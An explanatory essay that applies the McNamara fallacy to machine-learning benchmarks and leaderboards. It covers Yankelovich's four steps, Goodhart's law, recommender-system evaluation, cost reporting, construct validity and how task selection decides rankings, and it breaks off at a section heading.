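# The McNamara fallacy as a criticism of machine-learning benchmarks and leaderboards

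## What the McNamara fallacy is and how it applies to benchmarks

The McNamara fallacy, or quantitative fallacy, is the error of basing decisions only on what is easily measured and treating what is not measured as unimportant or non-existent. The American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich named it in 1971 after Robert McNamara, who was known for managing by statistics, first as president of the Ford Motor Company and then as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Critics within machine learning have since applied the term to their field's benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare models, and to the public rankings based on them. They argue that too much research aims at a higher ranking, with little interest in whether a higher-ranked model is any better for the people who will use it.

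### Yankelovich's speech

Yankelovich described the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He laid out four steps, each worse than the last. A manager first measures whatever is easy to measure, which does no harm. The manager then disregards what is hard to measure or gives it an arbitrary number. The third step is to presume that what is hard to measure cannot matter much, and the fourth, which Yankelovich called "suicide", is to deny that it exists.

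He also gave a shorter definition, which Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces. People facing a complex problem full of intangibles measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because they find the other parts difficult to measure or because they assume those parts can't be very important. Difficulty is often a good practical reason to leave something unmeasured. People commit the fallacy when they go on, without noticing, to assume that the thing is unimportant, though the difficulty of measuring it is no evidence of that.

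Yankelovich said that business and government had rightly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's method, and that pushing a method to its extreme shows its strengths and its limits equally clearly. He was not attacking measurement, and was hardly attacking McNamara, whom he called brilliant and dedicated.

The four steps are older than 1972, the date many quotations give them. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy*, for example, credits them to "Corporate Priorities", a Yankelovich publication of that year. According to Today in Science History, the magazine Sales Management printed them on 15 November 1971, a month after the speech. The speech's October date also fits what survives of the club's programme, because Kodak's president addressed the same club on the same day in *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971).

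Accounts also differ on whether Yankelovich was thinking of Ford, which he knew at first hand, or of Vietnam. In the illustrated newsletter *The McNamara Fallacy*, Jono writes that Yankelovich gave Ford research on small cars that included both statistics and findings about what such cars meant to people. As Ford worked through the research, the findings about meaning dropped out, while the less significant demographic figures stayed in. A reply to a reader on Sketchplanations, the site that carries the newsletter, traces the name to Ford rather than the war. In other accounts, Yankelovich blamed the method for the American defeat in Vietnam, but he can hardly have put it that way in October 1971, when American troops were still fighting there. His remark about the method's fame in government suggests that he was thinking of the Pentagon as well as Ford, though it is less clear how much he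 was thinking of the war.

The Vietnam War is nonetheless the standard example of the fallacy. American commanders needed a way to measure progress against a guerrilla enemy, and they came to rely on the body count, the number of enemy dead, because it was easier to measure than morale, political support or the will to fight. Judged by body counts, the United States was winning, but it lost the war. McNamara's own analysts had seen the problem. According to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book by two of them, Enthoven and Smith, their office produced pilot studies that debunked the body count, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff brushed aside informal studies that Enthoven offered. Enthoven and Smith complained that nobody had insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. Like many critics of benchmarks, these critics of the body count worked with numbers themselves and wanted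 better analysis.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and scores

A benchmark is a fixed task with a shared dataset and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For example, a benchmark might use a thousand product reviews that human readers have marked as favourable or unfavourable. A model guesses the marks, and its score is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their benchmark scores. If the best score so far is 92 per cent, that is the state of the art, or SOTA, on this benchmark. SOTA-chasing is research whose main or only aim is to beat the best existing score, for instance by reaching 92.4 per cent.

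Many leaderboards cover several tasks and rank models by an aggregate score, one number that combines the results, usually by averaging. Suppose the makers of the review benchmark add 500 questions about short texts, and two models get the following results.

| | Reviews (1,000 items) | Questions (500 items) | Average over the two tasks | Average over all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 70 | 81.0 | 84.7 |
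| Model B | 84 | 80 | 82.0 | 82.7 |

Model B leads if each task counts equally, and Model A leads if each item does. Both are sensible ways to take an average. The same thing happens with real benchmarks. In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) scored models on their own chemistry benchmark and found that the order changed with the scoring rule, and even with the method of adding up the scores.

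Researchers needed shared benchmarks to compare their methods. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwritten characters, but each tested its method on its own data, so nobody could tell whose was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other people's methods on them. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4 per cent scored 19.6 per cent on the new data. Highleyman then offered copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping.

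In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Research groups worked on the same data and were evaluated in the same way, so that the agency could compare results and see progress. In the 2000s the Netflix Prize added open competition, offering a million dollars for the best algorithm for recommending films.

Highleyman warned that his characters were an incomplete and temporary standard, and that a formal one should be better thought out, but researchers adopted them as a benchmark anyway. Orr and Kang find that datasets still become benchmarks in a similarly informal way. A team picks a dataset, sometimes merely because it is available, and the team's model attracts citations. Later teams then have to report results on the same data if they want to claim the state of the art. This is close to Yankelovich's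 first step, measuring what is easy to measure, and like that step it does no harm as long as people remember how the dataset became a benchmark.

### How the fallacy differs from Goodhart's law

Critics of leaderboards often cite Goodhart's law alongside the McNamara fallacy. The law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This is a different criticism, as two cases show.

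A clinic might use a leaderboard to choose a model for sorting incoming letters. The top model scores 92 per cent and the next scores 91. Both scores are accurate and nobody has gamed the test, but the top model costs thirty times as much to run, and the leaderboard has no column for cost. If the clinic buys by rank alone, it pays thirty times the price to get about one more letter in a hundred right. This bad decision is an example of the McNamara fallacy because the clinic relied on what the leaderboard measured and ignored what it left out.

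Suppose developers who want first place train a model on the test questions, and it scores 97 on the test but 85 on fresh questions of the same kind. The 97 overstates what the model can do, and it would mislead even a buyer who had also weighed cost, speed and everything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Orr and Kang note that a dataset commonly used to train language models contained test examples from GLUE, a well-known set of language-understanding tasks. Such leaks can be accidental. They make the score unreliable even when nobody was trying to raise it, and developers have less reason to look for them when high scores are rewarded.

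The remedies differ too. A fresh set of secret questions would expose the model that had memorised the old ones, but it would not help the clinic, whose score was already accurate and whose running costs would stay the same. A column for running cost would help the clinic but would not correct the inflated score of 97.

Running cost is an awkward example of the McNamara fallacy in that money is easy to count, whereas Yankelovich was worried about intangibles, such as what a small car means to its owner. The clinic still commits the fallacy in the sense that matters here, which is treating something as unimportant because the ranking does not measure it. Some omissions from leaderboards are easy to fix, while others, such as whether doctors will trust the sorted pile, are hard to measure in any form. Critics of leaderboards should say which kind they mean.

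In practice, Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy reinforce each other. Officers in Vietnam had reason to believe that units were inflating the body count, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Even an honest count would have revealed little about political support, and ignoring that gap is the McNamara fallacy. An organisation that decides by one number alone gives people a stronger motive to inflate it and deprives itself of other evidence that might expose the inflation. Alampara and colleagues trace both problems to the compression of many qualities into one score, which allows developers to raise the score without improving those qualities.

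### The charge as an argument

Critics rarely make the whole case against leaderboards in one place. Their complaints together form an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Rankings leave out things that matter for the purpose a model is meant to serve.
2. The makers of rankings combine what they do include by arbitrary choices, and readers take the result to measure more than it does.
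3. Researchers and reviewers decide by rank and treat the rest as unimportant.

Conclusion: rankings lead research away from its purpose.

Rankings almost certainly leave things out, since every measurement does, so a critic has to show that the omissions matter. If the missing qualities rise and fall with the score, a ranking by score alone will still put the right model on top. Whether an omission matters also depends on the ranking's purpose. Someone choosing a model for a product wants what economists call utility, the benefit a particular user gets from a model, counting all its qualities and costs. A scientist who wants to know whether one training method learns faster than another may be right to ignore the cost of running the resulting model.

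The premise about scores contains two separate complaints. The first is about arithmetic. In the table above, the leader depends on which of two reasonable averages is used. This corresponds to the part of Yankelovich's second step about assigning an arbitrary number. Later summaries of the four steps, including those by Jono and by Alampara and colleagues, keep only the other part, about disregarding what is hard to measure. The second complaint is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Sorting product reviews well shows that a model can sort product reviews, but readers may credit it with much more if the benchmark's name refers to "language understanding".

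The criticism depends mostly on its premise about researchers and reviewers. The McNamara fallacy is a mistake people make when they use a measure, and people who know the limits of a partial, somewhat arbitrary ranking can use it well. Critics therefore have to show what authors report, what reviewers ask for, and which projects researchers drop because they would not reach the top of a table. Evidence about the benchmarks themselves, however damning, cannot establish how people behave. Even if academic researchers do behave as the critics claim, the conclusion could fail if others compensate, for instance companies that test a model for cost and usefulness before they adopt it.

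Two groups of critics use McNamara's name. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, apply the criticism to their own field, recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to users. Alampara and colleagues apply it to machine learning in materials science, where they warn of "phantom progress", scores that rise with no matching gain in practice. Others make a similar case without using his name. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use the concept of utility to argue that leaderboards for language processing neglect what users care about. Three papers from 2021 add to the argument: Raji and colleagues on benchmarks that claim to test general abilities, Dehghani and colleagues on how far the choice of tasks decides which model wins, and Koch and colleagues on which datasets research communities come to rely on.

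## What rankings leave out

The first premise holds only if the qualities a ranking omits do not simply rise and fall with its score. Recommender systems are a good test of this because the companies that run them can compare a model's score on stored data with what live users then do.

### Recommender systems

Most academic papers on recommender systems rely on offline experiments, which use stored data instead of live users. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer describe the usual design. Researchers start with a table of known ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Most cells are empty. The researchers hide some of the ratings, train a model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden ratings. A common score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted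 and true ratings. A lower RMSE is better. If the hidden ratings are 5, 3, 4 and 2 and the model predicts 4, 3, 5 and 2, the squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, their average is 0.5, and the RMSE is about 0.71.

The experiment is inexpensive and repeatable, but it tests only whether a model can predict what people like, not whether recommending those things does any good. Jannach and Bauer give the example of a shop that correctly predicts that a customer will want an item the customer would have bought anyway. The shop gains little from recommending it, and may even lose a sale, because the recommendation takes up space that could have gone to something the customer would not otherwise have thought of. Stored data record what people bought, but not what they would have bought without the recommendation.

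Offline tests, which use stored data, also reward a model for finding items that users had already found, as Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) point out in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*. If the model suggests a film that a user would have loved but never came across, the data contain no rating to show that the suggestion was good.

These flaws matter because the models that do best offline often don't do best with live users. Jannach and Bauer cite an experiment by Garcin and colleagues on the news site Swissinfo, in which recommending the most popular articles was the best strategy offline, but a more adaptive method did much better on the live site. Several other studies found that users did not necessarily think more highly of recommendations from the more accurate algorithm. Netflix never put the winning entry of its million-dollar competition into production, according to *Recommender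 Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024), and the company complained in a later paper that offline results were often a poor guide to success after deployment.

So the premise holds for recommender systems, where the score leaves out something that matters and that does not reliably rise with the score. This does not mean the premise holds for all machine learning. Jannach and Bauer contrast their field with translation and image recognition, where they think higher accuracy is a safer sign of a better system.

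Jannach and Bauer reviewed the 2018 and 2019 proceedings of AAAI and IJCAI, two large general conferences on artificial intelligence, to see how far their field depends on offline tests. Of the 117 papers they found on recommender systems, over 92 per cent used only offline experiments. A few added a user study, in which participants try a system and researchers record what they do and think, and a few others briefly reported a field test on a live service. At RecSys, the specialist conference, which explicitly invites user-centred research, almost three in four papers still used only offline experiments. More recently, Jannach and colleagues examined 65 papers on recommender systems from the 2022 to 2024 proceedings of SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, and found that none relied on a user study. The venues differ, so the figures don't show a trend, but they give no sign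 of improvement.

These surveys record which methods researchers use but not why they use them. An author who runs only offline experiments may think that users' satisfaction is unimportant, which would be the McNamara fallacy, or may simply have no users to ask. When Jannach and Bauer discussed this with colleagues at conferences, they often found that everyone knew the limitations. The colleagues replied that "user studies are difficult" or that they would need a real system. Offline papers are also sometimes easier to publish. An author who claims only to predict ratings more accurately does not commit the fallacy. The problem arises when the author concludes from this that the recommendations are better. According to Jannach and Bauer, most published papers never state what the recommender is supposed to achieve, which makes it easy to go from the first claim to the second.

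They propose starting from the system's purpose and then choosing the measures. A music streaming service, for example, wants subscribers to renew, so it might want a recommender that keeps them engaged, perhaps by mixing songs they are sure to like with some they have never heard. Researchers can test part of this offline by measuring accuracy and novelty. They then need a user study to find out whether people follow the recommendations and would use the system again, and a field test to see whether subscribers listen more.

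Even the field test would measure only listening, because an effect on renewals is hard to detect. People who use live data can still commit the fallacy. Jannach and Bauer warn that a service can use sensational headlines to raise its click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, without benefiting in the long run. They would also keep offline experiments for some purposes, such as checking whether an algorithm recommends the same few popular items to everybody.

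Five years later, Said and colleagues found that researchers had changed their metrics but still tested mostly on historical data. Researchers now tend to score ranked lists of suggestions instead of predicted ratings, and measures such as precision, the share of suggested items that are relevant, have replaced RMSE. Even among papers specifically about evaluation, they report, 32 per cent used a single metric and over 70 per cent used three or fewer. New workshops welcome critical work, and platforms such as POPROX and Informfully make it easier to run studies with real users, but researchers have yet to adopt them consistently. Ekstrand, a co-author, helped to develop POPROX, so the group has an interest in its success, though that hardly affects their description of common practice. Like Jannach and Bauer, they think that researchers already know about the problem.

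Alampara and colleagues describe a similar problem in materials science. Researchers often score models that search for new materials on how well they predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, which helps to show whether the compound is stable. The score does not reflect whether a chemist can obtain the ingredients or find a reaction that produces the material, so a high-scoring model may propose materials that nobody can make. Similarly, properties with large datasets, such as computed band gaps, get more attention than properties that researchers must measure in a laboratory. Alampara and colleagues give these as illustrations and do not count how often they occur, but the omission is serious because researchers in the field hope to produce usable materials.

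### The leaderboard and the user as two consumers

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrow from microeconomics to treat both the leaderboard and the person who uses a model as consumers, each with a utility function that gives a model's utility to that consumer. They admit that it is odd to call an inanimate leaderboard a consumer, but doing so lets them compare its preferences with the user's. If a leaderboard represented its users perfectly, the two functions would be identical.

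The leaderboard's utility function depends only on rank, while the user's depends on accuracy, speed, size, energy use and whatever else matters for the job. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume only that improving one quality, with everything else equal, never makes a user worse off. From this they derive three gaps between the two functions.

Rankings leave out improvements that do not change a model's rank. Suppose that the best model on a task scores 92 per cent and the next best 81. A new model with 85 per cent takes second place. If its developers then raise its score to 88, it is still second, although its users get fewer wrong answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that developers therefore have little incentive to build a small, fast model with about 85 per cent accuracy, even if many people would be happy with one. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from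 another, they found that most entries were large models with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

The second gap is efficiency, which includes a model's size, energy consumption, training time and latency (the time it takes to answer). Most leaderboards ignore it, so a model can rank first and still be worthless to a user who cannot afford to run it. The paper's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had the best results on several tasks but was so large that other researchers could not fully reproduce it.

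The third omission is robustness and fairness. Users benefit from a model that handles unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs and works equally well for all groups of people, but these qualities don't affect its rank unless the test data cover them. Some leaderboards were exceptions even in 2020. SNLI's listed model size, though it did not use it in the ranking, and StereoSet's ranked language models by how free they were of bias.

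Since users differ, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose instead that leaderboards require developers to report costs and other practical figures, so that users can rank the models for themselves. An invented example shows how this would work. Model A is right 92 per cent of the time and takes 200 milliseconds to answer. Model B is right 85 per cent of the time and takes 20. Let a user's utility be the accuracy minus a penalty for each millisecond:

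utility = accuracy − (penalty × latency)

| Penalty per millisecond | Utility of Model A | Utility of Model B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 85 | A |
| 0.02 | 88 | 84.6 | A |
| 0.05 | 82 | 84 | B |

The models tie when 92 − 200p = 85 − 20p, where p is the penalty, so p = 7/180, or about 0.039. B is the better choice for someone who would give up more than 3.9 points of accuracy to save a tenth of a second. A programmer filtering chat messages in a fast online game might make that trade. Someone who sorts documents overnight has a penalty close to zero and is better off with A. An ordinary leaderboard ranks models as if everyone's penalty were zero.

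The formula is a simplification because its smooth penalty does not capture fixed requirements. If the game needs every answer within 100 milliseconds, Model A is useless to the programmer however accurate it is. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that users should also be able to filter out models that fail such a requirement. Some comparisons need no penalty. A Model C with 84 per cent accuracy and a latency of 50 milliseconds would be both less accurate and slower than B, so nobody who cares only about these two qualities should choose it. Removing every model that is beaten in this way leaves what economists call the Pareto frontier.

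Ethayarajh joined a team at Facebook AI and Stanford to put the proposal into practice. *Dynaboard* (Ma et al., 2021) describes a leaderboard that measures each model's accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness on the same hardware. By default, accuracy has half the weight and the other four share the rest. Users can change the weights, and the ranking updates to match.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that researchers built efficient models even though leaderboards did not encourage it. One of their examples is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, which is 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster and keeps 97 per cent of the original's language understanding. They argue that developers built such models because users wanted them, and that there would be more interest in them if leaderboards rewarded efficiency. That is plausible, but they do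 not measure how many useful models are missing. Leaving efficiency out of the rankings may have misled people who chose models by rank without stopping the field from producing the models those people needed.

### How far leaderboards now report cost

Cost reporting was still rare in late 2025 for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that publishes the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for nine benchmarks. On one of them, a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 per cent, while the company's smaller o4-mini scored 27 per cent at about a fifth of the cost.

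Cost is now much easier to find. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting the average cost, time and amount of output per task for every model on its Intelligence Index, a widely used aggregate score. The company's *Comparison of Models* also charts score against cost and marks the Pareto frontier. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a paper on a leaderboard for models that play games, lists each model's cost per turn and whether the model is on the frontier. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks third but is not on the frontier, because Gemini 4 Argon has a higher rating and costs about half as much per turn. The sixth-ranked model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is on the frontier and costs less than a fifth as much per turn as Fable.

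Figures like these let users do the calculation that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had in mind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page that compares Meta's models, Muse Wonder scores 44, costs $6.95 per task and takes 18 minutes, while Muse Ember scores 36, costs $0.14 and takes 4.2 minutes, both at their highest settings. Ember scores 8 points lower and costs $6.81 less per task. Ignoring time, it is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about 1.2 points to save a dollar per task.

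One reason for the change may be commercial. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that the best models have become so similar in ability that developers increasingly compete on cost, reliability and practical usefulness. If so, market competition has achieved some of what critics wanted from leaderboards.

Cost still has no effect on the headline rank. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One evaluation gives 5 per cent of the total for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up answers. None of the nine tests whether a model treats different groups of people equally. The company publishes results in other languages separately and warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

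A cost column can also mislead. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculates the costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from its logs, using a standard price list. One run's published cost of $489.29 was 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76, because of inconsistent accounting for text that the model had already processed and could reuse at a discount. The paper also finds that it is often unclear what the extra money buys. On a software-repair benchmark, the leading run cost $170.78 and solved seven more of the 48 tasks than a run that cost $34.16, a difference too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The leader may well be the better agent, but a buyer cannot tell from this benchmark whether it is worth five times the price. The recalculated costs also cover only the provider's charges, not the time that staff spend checking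 the agent's work, which could be the larger expense for many companies.

### Omissions that a new column cannot cure

The makers of a leaderboard without a latency column chose their measures poorly, but they did not commit the McNamara fallacy, because latency is easy to measure and adding a column would solve the problem. A user who picks the top model as though speed and price did not matter does commit the fallacy, as the clinic did when it bought by rank alone. A new column makes this mistake harder to excuse, but a user who reads only the ranks can still make it.

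Fairness is harder to score. Ma and colleagues test it by changing words in the input, such as "he" to "they" or "James" to "Jamal", and checking whether the model's answer changes. They acknowledge that there is no single best measure of fairness and that theirs might give people a false sense of it, but they "would rather have an imperfect metric than no metric at all". A model that gave the same answer to every question would get a perfect score on their test. Including the score keeps fairness in view, and researchers can replace it when they have a better one. But it comes close to the arbitrary figure in Yankelovich's second step, and a user who trusts the score may be worse off than one who sees no score and asks about fairness.

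For recommender systems, researchers cannot use stored data to measure the most important quality, which is whether a recommendation leads customers to buy something they would not have bought anyway. To measure that, a shop has to show the recommendation to some customers, withhold it from others chosen at random, and compare what the two groups buy. Companies run such experiments routinely, but most academics don't have access to a shop where they could do so. Of all the omissions that critics complain about, this is the closest to what Yankelovich described, since researchers leave out the purpose of the whole system mainly because it is hard to measure.

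## What a score or a ranking can show

A leaderboard could list every cost and still mislead people about the ability it ranks models by. The second premise of the case against leaderboards is that readers think scores measure more than they do, and that the people who make rankings combine scores in arbitrary ways.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a high score on a test of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" cannot establish a general ability, because the test's dataset is finite and its makers choose the contents at a particular time and place. They compare such tests to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street storybook, from which they took their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked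 "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

One of their two cases is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. Its creators described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". They took the categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers in another field had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and only about 2 per cent from China and India combined. The objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture, though in ordinary scenes they often aren't.

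The other case is GLUE, the set of language tasks mentioned earlier. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, considered 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or too little room for models to improve. The remaining tasks are all in English and hardly touch on pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, is harder and more varied but is also a short list of English tasks. When Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

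The finite size of a dataset is a weak objection by itself. We can learn about a whole country from a poll of a thousand people because the pollster knows which population the sample should represent and can choose people at random. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so GLUE's makers could not sample from one at random. Raji and colleagues make a stronger objection when they criticize how tasks get into a benchmark.

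"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" states, "We do not deny the utility of such benchmarks", but objects to the claim that they measure general ability. It argues that benchmarks should test concrete, well-defined tasks, as the Common Task Framework originally did with speech recognition and translation. For broader questions it recommends other methods, such as analysing a model's errors or writing test items that systematically probe one skill at a time.

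### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks connect their tests to the abilities they say they measure. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

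Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Roughly three in five benchmarks therefore had no definition or a disputed one. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

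A team that doesn't justify its benchmark may still have built a good one, so the figures are better evidence of poor justification than of bad tests. The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may be influential.

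In 12.3 per cent of cases, the makers took all their questions from datasets that were already available. Bean and colleagues explain how this can distort a test, using the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward ones. SNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, had a worse flaw. Researchers found that a model could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, when it could not have been judging how they relate.

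Some benchmarks are sound as long as people don't overstate what they measure. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) adapt their methods to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, which researchers should state and back with evidence. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Four of the steps they describe are relevant here.

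| Step | Conclusion about the model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do equally well on new items of the same kind | The test items are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do equally well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up when the data, the exact problem or the scoring rule changes |
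| Conceptualisation | It is equally good at the task itself | The problem, the data and the scoring rule all reflect the task |
| Decision | Someone should use it for a given purpose | The rule for choosing reflects the user's utility, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

ImageNet scores look unlikely to generalise fully, because researchers used the same test images for years and could learn from one another's results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in theory, designers who can see how i earlier models did on a test with N items can deliberately inflate the next score by an amount proportional to √(i/N). With 100 earlier results and 10,000 items, that is √0.01 = 0.1, or very roughly ten percentage points.

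The studies that Dehghani and colleagues cite found much less harm than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images by ImageNet's original procedure. Models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images but kept their order. The more recent and accurate models lost less, even though they had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slight differences between the two sets of images, not to reuse of the test set. A study of competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, also found no significant effect of reuse in classification contests.

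These findings are less reassuring for language models, whose training text may have included the test questions. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K.

ImageNet's rankings also carry over to other image tests. Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks, and the models finished in almost exactly the same order. The scores carry over badly and can drop sharply after small changes to the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers can use ImageNet rankings to track progress in image classification but should be wary of assuming that models will have the same error rates elsewhere. The consistent order partly answers Raji and colleagues, since it is evidence of something broader than skill at one dataset.

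ImageNet's scoring rule is harder to defend as a reflection of what people mean by recognising images. About a fifth of the images could reasonably have several labels, but each has only one. To allow for this, the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if the official label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog in a street with the label "miniature schnauzer". A model would get full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, though the second set of guesses is far more sensible.

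Claims that a language model can reason, or understand what people believe, need even more support. Researchers would need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that the theory links to that ability. Psychologists have found this difficult even for humans, and it is unclear whether their theories apply to language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka still think such tests are worth developing, because people use these models for many different jobs and cannot test them on every one.

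### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Even if every task were a valid test, someone would still have to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. Suppose two models get these scores.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of all three | Average without Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 68 | 74.3 | 74 |

Model B has the higher average, although A does better on two of the three tasks. If the makers had left out Task 2, A would lead by six points. Giving Task 2 less weight could also have put A ahead. Let w be the weight of Task 2, and let the other two tasks share the rest equally. A's total is then 80 − 20w and B's is 74 + w, so they tie when w = 6/21, or about 0.29. B wins if Task 2 counts for a third of the total, and A wins if it counts for a quarter.

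Averaging scores across tasks gives each task a weight, often without evidence that the weight is right. This only loosely resembles Yankelovich's second step, giving an arbitrary number to something hard to measure, because the scores are real measurements and only the weights are arbitrary. A buyer can also choose weights that suit a particular job, so that they aren't arbitrary. Using GLUE's total to measure language understanding is a closer match, because language understanding is hard to measure and the total reflects only the tasks that were selected.

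Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks affects rankings on real benchmarks. They ranked 55 models by their scores on different selections of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three.

The second figure may overstate the disagreement. Many of the 55 models were variations on one design, the Transformer, and two near-equal models that swap places over a tenth of a point produce a new order. Rank correlation is a better measure of overall disagreement because it takes in the whole list. Dehghani and colleagues use Kendall's version, which compares the rankings on every pair of models. It takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score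 1 and reversed ones score −1. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so their correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

VTAB is a benchmark of 19 image tasks that range from identifying flowers to finding signs of cancer in microscope images. Across 32 models, the correlation between the ranking on a single task and the ranking by total score averaged about 0.60. Leaving ties aside, this means a typical task ranks about one pair of models in five in the opposite order from the total, or about 99 of the 496 pairs. For some tasks the correlation was negative. Twelve different models came first on at least one task, so a hospital that wants to find cancer should compare models on the cancer task and ignore the total.

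Some models would not win under any choice of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues also compared ten designs on a sample of selections of SuperGLUE tasks, and three weak designs never reached the top five. They conclude that a benchmark with several tasks is quite good for weeding out poor models. It is much less good for identifying the best of the strong ones.

A benchmark's makers choose its tasks, but other researchers decide whether everyone has to use it. Dehghani and colleagues call this community bias. They checked the papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. By their count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This suits Transformers, which can compare the words of one text directly with those of another. Equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs.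 They also say that reviewers commonly criticise papers for omitting a familiar dataset, whether or not it suits the method, but they base this on general experience and give no count.

Having no standard benchmark can be worse. Researchers who work on recommender systems choose among many datasets, ways of dividing them and scoring rules. Dehghani and colleagues cite a case in which changing the scoring rule changed how the same methods ranked. Some papers on programs that play Atari games used 49 games and others used 57. With this much freedom, researchers can pick the test that favours their model, perhaps without realising it. A shared benchmark may be arbitrary, but researchers can't tailor it to each new paper.

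### How secure a lead is

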